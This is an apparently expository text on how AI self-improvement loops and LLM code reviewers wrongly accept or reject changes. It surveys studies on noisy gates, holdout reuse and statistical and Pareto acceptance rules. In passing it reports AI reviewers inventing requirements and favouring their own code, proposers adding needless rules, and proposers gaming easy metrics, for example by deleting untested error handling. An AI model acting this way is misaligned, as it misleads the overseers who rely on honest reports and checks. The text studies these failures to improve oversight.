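Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often this happens when the correct answer is known. They gave five models a task description with either a correct or a buggy program and asked whether the program met the description. The models couldn't run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the most elaborate asked for an explanation and a corrected program. These are the shares of correct programs that the models rejected on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems:

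| Reviewer | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

For all five models, the prompt that asked for a fix produced more false rejections than the plain prompt. Elaborate prompts often reduced false acceptances, but by less than they increased false rejections. On MBPP, another set of problems, GPT-4o accepted almost no buggy programs, down from 19, but rejected 451 correct ones, up from 184. Asking for a correction may suggest to the model that something needs correcting.

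In nearly half of the false rejections, the model claimed to find a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Some rejections may have been fair, since the descriptions are short and a "correct" solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings. But this ambiguity is unlikely to explain why rejection rates triple when only the prompt changes.

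Jin and Chen also tried a remedy that uses the reviewer's proposed fix as evidence. When a reviewer rejects a program, their filter runs the original and the fixed version on tests, and overturns the rejection if the original passes. This cut the average false rejection rate on MBPP from 69.0% to 28.9% and raised false acceptances by at most 2.5 points. The tests included the benchmark's own, which a correct program will pass, so the filter would do less well in a project with a thin or faulty test suite. It would also accept a lookup table that passed the suite. Still, it takes little work to check an objection by asking the reviewer for a failing input and running it.

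The five models are old by current standards, but newer ones haven't solved the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) collected programs that ten recent coding agents had submitted as finished, and paired each wrong program with a correct one by the same agent for the same request. Each model then reviewed 2,180 programs without knowing who had written them. The reviewers could write and run tests, and nearly all did.

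Seven models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong programs and 42% of the correct ones, so its verdict barely depended on whether a program was correct. If 75% of a loop's candidates were correct, filtering them with Astra would raise that share to just under 76% and reject more than half of the correct candidates. Filtering with Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models, would raise it to about 78%. These cases were difficult because each wrong program had already satisfied the agent that wrote it, and a reviewer would probably do better on a random sample of changes. But a loop needs a reviewer for cases like these, since the proposer has usually fixed the obvious faults.

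The strict reviewers, the GPT models, were much more lenient with their own programs. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected fewer of their own correct programs. A developer who switches to a GPT model to review another model's code would therefore see many more rejections, and might mistake these for better judgment even though many would be rejections of correct programs.

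Adding a second reviewer makes false rejections more common if either one can veto a change. Two reviewers who each reject 20% of good changes together reject 36% if their judgments are independent, but only 20% if they always object to the same ones. Reviewers with correlated judgments therefore catch fewer faults as a pair than independent reviewers would, but they also reject fewer good changes.

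The harm from a false rejection also depends on what happens next. Cuadron and Gupta told two GPT models that some of their correct programs, chosen at random, had failed verification, and let them attempt a repair. About 98% of the programs still worked afterwards. Wrongly rejecting one correct program in ten lowered the share of projects completed by at most 2 percentage points. In a loop that discards rejected candidates, the good change is lost unless the proposer happens to write it again.

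## Why does keeping every change that raises the score go wrong?

Keeping every change that raises the score can fill a program with worthless changes, even when the proposer isn't gaming the score and the tests are sound. Part of the difference between two versions' scores is chance, so a change can raise the score without improving the program.

Suppose a loop rewrites a coding agent's instructions and scores each version on 40 test tasks, each of which the agent solves half of the time. The loop adds a sentence that has no effect, then runs both versions afresh. The two scores tie about 9% of the time. Otherwise each version is equally likely to score higher, so the new version does so about 46% of the time. If the loop kept every change that raised the score, it would keep about nine out of 20 such changes. It would also keep some harmful changes, since a change that lowers the true success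 rate from 50% to 45% still scores higher about 29% of the time.

This problem arises only when chance affects the score. It doesn't occur with the sorting function's three tests, but it does in a loop that rewrites an agent harness, because a language model's answers vary from run to run and the tasks are a small sample of those the agent might face.

### A lucky score becomes the record

A loop can halve its computation by storing the incumbent's score instead of measuring it again each round, but a lucky score then remains the record to beat. Suppose the loop tries 20 candidates that all have a true success rate of 50%. The best of them will score about 65% on average, and a greedy gate will keep it and store that score. A later candidate with a true rate of 60% is a real improvement, but it will beat the stored score only about a quarter of the time. It would beat a fresh measurement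 of the incumbent nearly 80% of the time. The false acceptance can therefore cause a false rejection, and more in later rounds because the record never falls.

Storing the score reduces false acceptances because each record is harder to break than the last. On average, fewer than three of the 20 equal candidates would set a new record, whereas about nine would be accepted if the loop measured both versions every time.

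James Smith and Robert Winkler named the underlying effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, because that estimate is likely to contain a large error in its favour. This is regressional Goodhart in a choice among several candidates, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. If the candidates are equally good, the best score among four is about one standard deviation of the noise above the average, and the best among 16 is about 1.8 above.

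Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the gate compared them on a fixed set of tasks. To find which rewrites were real improvements, the researchers scored every candidate on 600 other tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the setting.

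Keeping every change that raises a noisy score lets in some harmful changes and makes them look like improvements. Hu and Tang work out a case where a change does as much harm as one standard deviation of the noise. If both are 5 points, the change raises the measured score and is kept about 16% of the time. When it is kept, the measured gain averages 2.6 points, although the true effect is a loss of 5.

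In the main study, whose design and hypotheses were fixed in advance, the gate reused the same tasks to decide which changes to keep. When it reused 16 tasks, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. When it reused 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Two existing prompt optimisers had the same problem. With 16 validation tasks, GEPA's scores were 26 points too high and MIPROv2's were 7 points too high.

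Hu and Tang call the effect of a lucky record "lock-in", though their evidence for it is indirect. With 16 tasks, changes that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, while their model predicts 9.7 for fresh tasks. A lucky incumbent would produce this pattern, because its luck is subtracted from every later candidate's measured gain. It is less clear how many good changes the loops lost this way, since few late candidates were clearly better than the incumbent.

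Changes that raise the score on one set of tasks can lower it on others. In *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, Wang (October 2026) tested an agent that shopped on a simulated website and earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each purchase. A gate kept a change to the agent's small plugins only if the average reward rose on 20 held-out tasks. Across six runs, the average gain at the gate was 0.0064, but on 60 fresh tasks the final plugins scored 0.0486 lower than the starting ones.

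Wang is too confident in arguing that noise can't explain opposite signs at these magnitudes. If the rewards were all 0 or 1 and averaged 0.25, the mean of 60 rewards would have a standard error of about 0.056, so one run could show a loss of this size by chance. Averaging over runs makes that less likely, but the probe used one model, one kind of task and two runs per condition. Its result is consistent with Hu and Tang's larger study but would be weak evidence on its own.

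### Reusing the same tests

A gate's held-out tests become less reliable with reuse, as happened with the three-pass sorting function. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large this effect can be, using data with no real pattern to find. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by a coin flip, and split them into a training half and a holdout half. A simulated analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label, checked each one on the holdout, and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in both halves. The analyst then combined the best 500 into one rule for predicting the label.

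No rule could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored more than 63% on both halves. The holdout score seemed to confirm the result only because the holdout had been used to choose the 500 numbers. Each number correlated slightly with the holdout labels by chance, and together these correlations added 13 points to the score. A loop that accepts hundreds of small changes based on the same tasks can build up a false gain in the same way.

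The researchers' remedy is a reusable holdout, which limits what each check reveals. When the analyst asks about a rule, their algorithm compares the rule's scores on the training data and the holdout. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Otherwise, it returns only the training score. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the experiment with random data, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy. In an improvement loop, the visible tests would serve as the training data and the gate's tests as the holdout.

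Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores. A team can climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the problem by submitting many sets of random answers, keeping the sets that happen to score above 50%, and submitting the majority vote among them. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats that best score.

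With an ordinary leaderboard, this attack can make the error grow in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions. The Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10 and the Ladder's by about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also suggest why people sometimes reuse a holdout without much harm. An analyst who asks only whether a new version scores well above the previous best is in effect using the Ladder.

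A developer can copy this by requiring a minimum improvement in the score and by not showing the proposer the exact scores of rejected candidates. But the formal guarantees don't transfer to a small loop. The Ladder experiment used 4,000 labels for the leaderboard, and the reusable holdout experiment used 10,000 examples, far more than the 40 tasks in the example above.

### Counting tasks won and lost

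A gate can make better use of so few tasks with a paired comparison, which runs both versions on the same tasks and looks only at those where the results differ. A win is a task that the candidate solves and the incumbent fails, and a loss is the reverse. If the change makes no difference, each of these tasks is equally likely to be a win or a loss, so the *p*-value is the probability of getting at least this many wins from the same number of fair coin flips.

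Suppose the candidate wins five tasks and loses three. Its score rises by two tasks, and a greedy gate keeps it. But a fair coin gives five or more heads in eight tosses 93 times out of 256, so *p* is about 0.36 and the record proves little. Eight wins and no losses has a probability of 1 in 256, or about 0.004. The net gain alone can't show the difference in strength between two records:

| Wins and losses | Net gain | *p*-value |
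|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 2 tasks | 0.36 |
| 12 and 7 | 5 tasks | 0.18 |
| 5 and 0 | 5 tasks | 0.03 |
| 8 and 0 | 8 tasks | 0.004 |

The second and third candidates raise the score equally, but the second one's gain could easily be luck.

Comparing two versions on the same tasks also removes the noise from differences in task difficulty. If the versions disagree on half of the 40 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 11 percentage points. If they disagree on only a tenth, it is 5 points. Blum and Hardt chose a paired test for one version of the Ladder because competing entries often fail on the same items.

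### Evidence as a bet

An ordinary *p*-value is valid only if the developer decides in advance how many tasks to run. Checking after every task and stopping as soon as *p* falls below 0.05 gives a change many chances to pass by luck. PACE, which ZayxShawn published in June 2026, avoids this by treating the comparison between the old and new versions as a series of bets. It starts with a stake *E* of 1 and bets half of *E* on the new version at each task. A win multiplies *E* by 1.5, a loss by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. PACE keeps the change as soon as *E* reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

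| Task | Incumbent | Candidate | *E* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | solved | 1 |
| 2 | failed | solved | 1.5 |
| 3 | failed | solved | 2.25 |
| 4 | solved | failed | 1.13 |
| 5 | failed | failed | 1.13 |
| 6 to 12 | failed | solved | 19.2 after the seventh win |
| 13 | failed | solved | 28.8: keep |

With one loss, the candidate needed ten wins to pass. Without the loss, eight would have been enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. The gate stopped after 13 tasks, so the other 27 did not have to be run.

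The threshold is 20 because the accepted error rate is 5%, or 1 in 20. If the change is worthless, each task is equally likely to multiply the stake by 1.5 or 0.5, so the expected stake stays at 1 however long the game lasts. This also holds for a gambler who stops on reaching 20. The stake therefore can't reach 20 more than 5% of the time, because its average would then exceed 1. The gate can check after every task and still accept a worthless change at most 5% of the time.

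ZayxShawn tested the gate on Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In each round, a separate model proposed one edit to the system prompt. The gate used 40 tasks, and the researcher audited each decision on 120 fresh ones. In the first experiment, the prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement in the audit. PACE kept only the removal of the harmful instruction. The smaller of the two models tested gained 57 points with either method. The larger one gained an average of 74 points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance, whose results varied much more between runs.

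The second experiment had no large gain to find, and the models answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit found no improvement in 72% to 100% of them. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE kept almost no changes, so accuracy stayed where it had started.

These results clearly show that a greedy gate accepts noise, but they provide less evidence about the value of betting. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE when the gain was large. The experiments also cover only prompt edits, one family of small models, and three to five runs per condition.

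The guarantee applies to each decision, not to a whole run, so a gate with a 5% error rate may accept up to five of 100 worthless candidates. The guarantee also assumes that a worthless candidate has an even chance on each task. Hu and Tang point out that this assumption fails when a loop picks the best of several candidates before testing it or reuses tasks that shaped earlier choices. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reuse as an empirical question.

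### Making losses count for more

A change that wins twelve tasks and loses seven breaks seven things that used to work. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, published a gate in September 2026 that penalises this directly. Their agents improved by editing a "skill document", a file of written instructions for doing a kind of work. If *w* is the number of wins and ℓ the number of losses, the gate keeps an edit only if it meets three conditions:

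- The weighted gain *w* − λℓ is positive, where λ is at least 1.
- The wins are too many to be luck, given that weight.
- The losses are at most a set share of the tasks that the incumbent solved.

With λ = 1, the second condition is the paired test above. With λ = 2, a loss counts as much as two wins, so the test requires evidence that the edit wins more than two thirds of the tasks whose results it changes. Eight wins and no losses then give a *p*-value of (2/3)⁸, or 0.04. Adding one loss raises it to 0.14, and the gate rejects the edit at the usual 5% level. Five wins and three losses fail the first condition, because 5 − 2×3 is negative.

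Wang and colleagues compared SAGE's gate with a greedy one on five benchmarks and four models, using the same method to propose edits. The edits accepted by the greedy gate broke as many as 45.6% of the tasks the agent had already solved. With SAGE, the rate was lower in 19 of the 20 benchmark-model combinations, equal in the other, and often zero. A gate can also break few tasks by accepting few edits, so the final scores are better evidence. They were higher with SAGE in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Counting wins and losses task by task, without the significance test, accounted for 6.2 of those points.

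The benefit was largest on the benchmarks where the greedy gate did the most damage. The researchers tuned their gate's three settings on held-out data, which a developer would have to do again for each new kind of task. Their test also needs a pass or fail result for each task, so it can't compare running times or graded scores. Like PACE, it controls the chance of error in a single comparison, but not across a whole run.

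A single score for a whole change doesn't show which parts of it helped. In *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), a proposer sometimes added a rule against a failure that had never happened. A gate that required a higher score rejected this rule when it was submitted alone, but in 2 of 60 runs the proposer submitted it together with two real fixes. The score rose from 8 to 12, so the gate accepted all three edits, and the useless rule was still there in the fourth round. Testing each edit separately can avoid most of this, but it takes more runs.

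### Errors over a whole run

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, aim to control the share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by more than a set tolerance, counted over the whole run. Their gate, TRUST, uses bets like PACE's but divides an error budget across the rounds. If a developer allows 10% over 20 rounds, the allowance starts at 0.5% per round, and the first candidate needs *E* to reach 200. The allowance grows with each acceptance, because one more mistake is then a smaller share of the accepted changes. After four acceptances it is 2.5%, and *E* has to reach only 40. A language model can shift more of the budget to candidates that look promising before the test.

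TRUST also sets a stricter threshold for accepting changes on tasks that earlier rounds have used. The developer has to choose the size of this correction, and the guarantee holds only if it is at least as large as the real bias, which nobody can observe directly. Across three benchmarks and two models, on average, 45.59% of the changes a greedy gate accepted were worse than the incumbent, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. Gao and colleagues also report a higher final gain with TRUST than with other statistical gates, 24.84 points on average.

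Hu and Tang's results were less favourable. In their planned study, neither of two stricter rules gave better final quality than greedy acceptance over complete runs. One rule chose a candidate on half of the tasks and confirmed it on the other half, and the other set its threshold from the results of a pilot run. A larger set of tasks raised the true gains on question classification but not on the mathematics problems.

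These findings may be compatible. All four studies of stricter gates found that greedy acceptance overstates gains, and three found that it kept many bad changes. Rejecting more bad changes should improve the software only if those changes do real damage or replace something good, and Wang and colleagues found the largest benefit in those cases. Lock-in may also explain part of Hu and Tang's result, because a greedy gate that compares candidates with a record score set by luck is already strict, to a degree nobody chose.

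Audit tests that the gate never uses also correct a loop's inflated record of progress. When Hu and Tang scored the first and current versions on 64 such tasks, the estimated gain was right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points.

### What a strict gate misses

Strict gates reject many real improvements. The table below returns to the agent with 40 tasks and a true success rate of 50%. It gives the chance that each gate keeps a worthless change, and the chance that it keeps one that raises the true rate to 60%:

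| Gate | Keeps the worthless change | Keeps the real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, both versions run afresh | 46% | 79% |
| Greedy, against the record of 20 earlier equal candidates | 4% | 25% |
| Paired test at the 5% level | 3% | 17% |
| PACE | 2% | 11% |

The figures assume that the incumbent has a 50% chance of passing each task. Pairing helps more when some tasks are always easy and others always hard, so the last two gates would often do better in practice. Even so, PACE would reject a candidate that wins four tasks and loses none, because *E* reaches only 5.1.

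More tasks help the ordinary paired test, which needs about 300 to detect this improvement 80% of the time. They help PACE much less because its bet is fixed. A win adds 50% to the stake and a loss removes 50%, so one of each leaves 75%. The stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the versions differ. The improved candidate in the example wins 60% of them, and PACE would accept it less than half the time even with unlimited tasks. A smaller bet would fix this but make large gains slower to prove. With a 20% bet, a candidate needs 17 straight wins instead of eight.

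ZayxShawn's own experiments show the same loss. When the planted instruction was less harmful and removing it was worth only 18 points, greedy acceptance gained all 18 and PACE gained 14. In Wang's shopping experiments, the gate accepted 2.7 changes per ten-round run when it required any gain in reward, and 0.7 when it required a gain of more than 0.05.

How strict a gate should be depends on what the proposer usually offers. Hu and Tang give a formula for the margin that maximises the expected gain of a single round. Suppose the true effects of the proposer's changes have mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and the noise in the measured difference has standard deviation *e*. If the errors of different candidates are independent, the gate should accept a measured gain above

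−μ × *e*² / *s*².

Keeping every change that raises the score is right only if the average proposed change neither helps nor harms. Suppose instead that the average change lowers the true score by 3 points, and that the true effects have a spread of 5 points. With 40 tasks, if the old and new versions get different results on half of them, the noise in the measured gain is about 11 points, and a change should be kept only if its measured gain exceeds a margin of 15 points. With 300 tasks, the margin should be only 2 points. Proposals tend to get worse as the easy gains run out, so a margin that suits the first rounds will probably be too low for later ones.

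## Which changes does a Pareto gate wrongly accept or reject?

A loop that checks only one score can make a program slower, larger or more expensive to run without anyone noticing. A Pareto gate guards against this by comparing versions on several metrics. It keeps a candidate only if the candidate Pareto-dominates the current version, meaning it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Gates often tolerate small losses.

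Suppose a sorting program passes all 40 of its tests, takes 100 milliseconds on a long list and uses 50 megabytes of memory. Three candidates also pass every test:

| Version | Time | Memory | Strict Pareto gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 100 ms | 50 MB | |
| A | 80 ms | 50 MB | keeps it |
| B | 40 ms | 51 MB | discards it |
| C | 100 ms | 49.9 MB | keeps it |

Most developers would choose B, which is more than twice as fast as the incumbent and uses 2% more memory. The gate rejects B but would accept C, even though no user could notice a difference between C and the incumbent.

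A Pareto frontier is the set of versions that no other version dominates. A, B and C are all on it, so a loop that keeps the whole frontier can build on any of them later and leave the final choice to whoever deploys the program. The prompt optimiser GEPA does roughly this, keeping prompts that do best on at least one validation task and picking parents for new prompts from among them. But its entry test is a greedy gate. According to So and colleagues, a new prompt has to beat its parent on four tasks.

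Keeping a frontier avoids losing B, but noise makes it accept too many changes. Suppose a worthless candidate is equally likely to measure better or worse than the incumbent on each of ten independent metrics. The incumbent dominates it only if it measures worse on all ten, which happens once in 1,024 cases, so the frontier keeps almost all such candidates, while a strict gate on the same metrics rejects almost all of them.

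### How errors grow with the number of metrics

Suppose a gate watches *m* independent metrics, and a change has no real effect on any of them. Each metric has a probability *a* of showing a spurious gain and *b* of showing a spurious loss. The gate keeps the change if no metric shows a loss and at least one shows a gain:

P(keep) = (1 − *b*)^*m* − (1 − *a* − *b*)^*m*

The first term is the probability that no metric shows a loss, and the second is the probability that no metric moves. With ten metrics and a 5% chance of each error, the difference is 0.599 − 0.349, or 25%. With one metric it would be 5%.

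A Pareto gate can also reject a real improvement. Suppose a change improves one of the ten metrics by enough that the gain always shows, and leaves the other nine unchanged. The gate accepts the change only if none of those nine shows a spurious loss. If each has an independent 5% chance of showing one, the change passes with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%, and the gate rejects it 37% of the time.

| Number of metrics | Worthless change kept | Real improvement discarded |
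|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 18% | 19% |
| 10 | 25% | 37% |
| 20 | 24% | 62% |

Each metric a developer adds increases both false acceptances and false rejections, up to about 13 metrics. Beyond that, false acceptances fall, but only because the gate rejects nearly every change.

These figures assume independent metrics. If all ten always moved together, they would act as one metric, with a 5% false acceptance rate and no false rejections of this kind. Running time and electricity use come close to that. Most sets of metrics probably fall between these two cases.

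*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Harness, a system for rewriting agent harnesses that accepts a change if its total score rises on at least one of two task sets and falls on neither. A simplified version tested by So and colleagues splits 40 tasks into halves. If a worthless change is equally likely to raise or lower each half's score, the formula gives an acceptance rate of at most one third, whatever the chance of a tie. In their test, the gate accepted 32% of edits that changed nothing, compared with 40% for a greedy gate and 1% for a paired test, which counts tasks won and lost.

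The 5% loss rate in the table assumes a tolerance for small measured losses. Without one, a continuous metric such as running time shows a loss half the time even when nothing has changed. With five such metrics, a neutral change passes only 1 time in 32. A change that clearly improves one of them and doesn't affect the other four passes only 1 time in 16.

A tolerance of about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise brings the rate of false losses down to 5% per metric. Gains need a margin of the same size. If any rise counts as a gain but only falls beyond the tolerance count as losses, a gate with ten metrics accepts 60% of worthless changes, since at least one metric has nearly always risen a little.

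Two changes to the rule reduce these errors. The first is to name in advance the metric that a candidate should improve. A worthless change then passes only if it shows a spurious gain on that metric and no loss on the other nine, which happens 3% of the time instead of 25%. The gate still discards 37% of real improvements. The second is to lower the chance of a spurious result on each metric from 5% to 0.5%. This alone reduces both errors to about 5%, but it takes about two and a half times as many measurements at the same tolerance.

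### A tolerance that does not fit the noise

A simulation of credit checks shows both the value of a no-regression rule and the harm a badly chosen tolerance can do. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) models an agent that reviews alerts about loan applicants and flags or clears them. Partway through, the regulator reinterprets the rules, and the improvement loop has to adapt the agent. The gate accepts a change only if the kind of error that prompted it falls by a statistically significant amount and no more than 0.5% of the cases the incumbent judged correctly turn wrong.

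Analysts in the simulation reviewed every flag but only 5% of cleared cases, so most missed cases went unseen. Across 90 runs, a loop that kept any change with fewer visible errors accepted 550 changes, 309 of which made the agent worse. The agent's false alarms fell because it had stopped flagging. By the end of 49 runs, it was missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. With the full gate, the loop accepted 144 of 7,449 candidate changes. None of the 144 was harmful on held-back cases, though Akhtyamov calls this a weak test because those cases closely resembled the ones the gate used.

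The same gate rejected the exactly correct version 24 times in the hardest setting, and five of the ten runs there never recovered. The simulated agent slips on 2% of cases, whichever version it runs. When it slipped on a case the old rule got wrong, the slip accidentally gave the right answer, and the corrected rule turned that success into an error. Corrections that affect more cases produce more of these errors, so the gate was most likely to reject the largest corrections. Doubling the tolerance to 1% let all ten runs recover. Akhtyamov proposes scaling the tolerance to the noise expected on the cases a candidate changes.

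Widening the tolerance can't help if the gate protects behaviour that nobody wants any more. When Akhtyamov left the old rule's answers in the gate's test data, the gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including the correct one 470 times. A software project has the same problem when a requirement changes and the tests for the old requirement stay in the suite.

The agent and the proposer were simple programs without any language model, and the list of possible edits always included the right one. The simulation therefore tests the gate's logic but doesn't measure how often real proposers would run into these problems.

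### Trade-offs and metrics at their ceiling

Candidate B showed how a strict gate loses worthwhile trade-offs, but a real case is less clear-cut. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools and notes. Its gate allows the score on either of two task sets to fall by at most 0.03 and the cost to rise to at most 1.5 times the incumbent's. In October 2026 the gate tested a version with four lessons the system had drawn from 16 earlier runs. The lessons included not repeating searches recorded in earlier notes.

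| | Incumbent | Candidate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on held-in tasks | 0.927 | 0.944 | at least 0.897 |
| Score on held-out tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | at least 0.970 |
| Cost, relative to the incumbent | 1 | 2.02 | at most 1.5 |

The gate rejected the candidate for doubling the cost. On this evidence that was reasonable, because the gain of 0.017 came from a single run and was smaller than the gate's allowance for noise.

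The lessons may still be useful. The incumbent already had a perfect score on the held-out tasks and had only 0.073 left to gain on the held-in tasks. The lessons made the agent run more experiments, which raised the cost but could raise the scores only slightly. They came from hard research problems, where extra experiments might have helped more. Ganesan calls the choice between cost and score a policy question for a person to decide, but a fixed limit of 1.5 settles it in advance for every candidate, including one with a large gain.

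A metric at its ceiling can count against a candidate but not in its favor. Zayx Shawn found that near the ceiling even a greedy gate accepts almost nothing, since there is little left to gain. A Pareto gate can keep accepting improvements as long as another metric has room to rise.

*ParetoSaddler* (Qian, Park et al., 2026) used the cost of running an agent in this way. The system, which improves agent harnesses, first runs a candidate and its parent three times each on three tasks, then reweights those runs at random 10,000 times. The candidate advances if, in at least 70% of the draws, it has either higher quality, however much its cost rises, or lower cost with a loss of no more than 10 points of quality. A candidate that advances gets a larger test on separate tasks and stays available as a parent for later versions.

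This first stage is much laxer than a strict Pareto gate. If the rule compared only averages, a worthless candidate would fail only if it were both worse and more expensive, so about three in four would pass. That is tolerable for a screen followed by a second test, but too risky for a gate that replaces the incumbent immediately.

Four of the candidates show what a strict gate would have done with the same first-stage results:

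| Candidate | Quality | Cost | Strict gate | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter email searches | 100%, unchanged | −40% | keeps it | +1.5 points of quality, −16% cost |
| Limits on exploration | 100% to 98.7% | −17% | discards it | +0.7 points, −22% cost |
| Better but more expensive | 83.7% to 87.6% | +10.5% | discards it | Led to stronger versions |
| Cheaper but worse | −5.6 points | −7% | discards it | −2.8 points, +11% cost |

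ParetoSaddler kept the first candidate because it was cheaper at equal quality. Its parent read full emails and looked up contacts one at a time, while the candidate read short summaries and looked up contacts in batches. A gate that considered only quality would have rejected the candidate, because both versions succeeded in all nine runs. Those runs were weak evidence of equal quality. Even if they had been independent, a version that failed a quarter of the time would have had about a 7.5% chance of passing all nine.

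The larger test suggests the decision was sound. The new version succeeded in 109 of 195 runs and its parent in 106, which is no evidence of higher quality but makes a large drop in quality unlikely. The saving shrank from 40% to 16%, but it clearly came from the agent reading less text.

The strict gate wrongly rejected the second candidate. Its parent had a perfect score on the three tasks, so one slightly worse run counted as a loss, but the candidate was cheaper and did at least as well on the larger test. The third candidate is a real trade-off. Qian and colleagues compared their rule with one that kept only cheaper candidates. The cheaper-only rule advanced three candidates instead of 11, and its search ended with a worse final version. Chance also affects each search, so this comparison alone is limited evidence.

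The fourth candidate shows how a gain on a less important metric can mislead. Nearly all of its cost saving came from one task, on which quality also fell sharply. An agent that gives up early costs less to run, so a low cost can be a sign of failure. Comparing averages with a 10-point quality tolerance would have advanced this candidate, but ParetoSaddler's reweighting rejected it.

A strict Pareto gate would have rejected the fourth candidate too, but it would accept candidate C, the sorting program that saved 0.1 megabytes. More measurement only makes it more certain that this small saving is real. The developer has to set a minimum worthwhile gain for each metric, separately from the allowance for noise. Otherwise the proposer can get changes accepted by working on whichever metric is easiest to improve. If code length is a metric, for example, deleting error handling that no test covers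 counts as an improvement.

A weighted score, such as quality minus a fixed multiple of resource use, would handle both B and C sensibly. B's large gain in speed would outweigh its small loss in memory, and C's gain would be too small to matter. But the weights also let a loop trade correctness for speed, so some metrics need a firm limit regardless of gains in the others.

### When tolerated losses add up

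A tolerance usually applies to the difference between the candidate and the incumbent, so losses can accumulate. If a gate allows each accepted change to make a program 1% slower, 50 changes can make it 64% slower without breaking the rule. Ganesan's limits would allow five accepted changes to multiply the cost by 7.6 and lower each score by 0.15. That hasn't happened, because the gate rejected the only candidate derived from the system's own lessons.

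Gao and colleagues include this effect in their guarantee for TRUST, the gate that limits errors over a whole run. TRUST accepts a candidate once there is enough evidence that it is less than 10 points worse than the previous incumbent. The formula for the guaranteed final gain therefore subtracts up to 10 points for every accepted change that is worse than its predecessor. In practice, the largest fall from an earlier peak averaged at most 0.27 points in any of six settings, compared with up to 8.48 points for a greedy gate. Most accepted candidates were real improvements, so they rarely used the allowance. A proposer that traded a little of one metric for small gains on another would use the allowance every time.

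Measuring the tolerance from a fixed baseline, such as the version at the start of the run, limits the total loss. But the baseline goes out of date. If the loop has doubled the program's speed, a candidate that loses nearly all of that gain still beats the starting version. The developer can instead save a good recent version, rerun it alongside each candidate, and replace it only after a larger test has confirmed an improvement. Rerunning it matters because its stored score may have been lucky, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

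### Why no-regression rules stall near the top

Cai and colleagues show that even a well-designed no-regression rule has a performance ceiling. They separate the tasks that the incumbent fails from those it solves. Let *Z* be the share it fails, *L* the amount by which a candidate's results on those tasks raise the overall score, and δ the largest average change that the rule allows on the solved tasks. Then

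overall gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*) × δ.

The second term assumes the worst case, that all of the allowed change is a loss. For example, suppose the incumbent fails 20% of tasks and the rule allows an average change of 5 points on the other 80%. Losses on the solved tasks could lower the overall score by 4 points, so a candidate has to raise it by more than 4 points through the failed tasks, which means fixing more than a fifth of them in one change.

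If the incumbent fails only 4% of tasks, even a candidate that fixed every failure would gain only 4 points, less than the possible loss of 4.8 points. With a pass or fail score, this rule can't approve any further change once the incumbent solves about 95% of tasks. If measurement error takes up another 2 points, that limit falls to about 93%.

The ceiling comes from the rule, not the agent. Cai and colleagues' alternative subtracts each candidate's measured loss instead of the largest loss the rule allows, so it can approve a small gain from a candidate that breaks nothing. As the remaining gains shrink, confirming them takes more runs. In the worst cases Cai and colleagues construct, halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the number of runs that any reliable procedure needs. With the test they design for their own rule, each halving requires about 16 times as many runs,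 because it quadruples both the number of tasks and the number of runs on each task.

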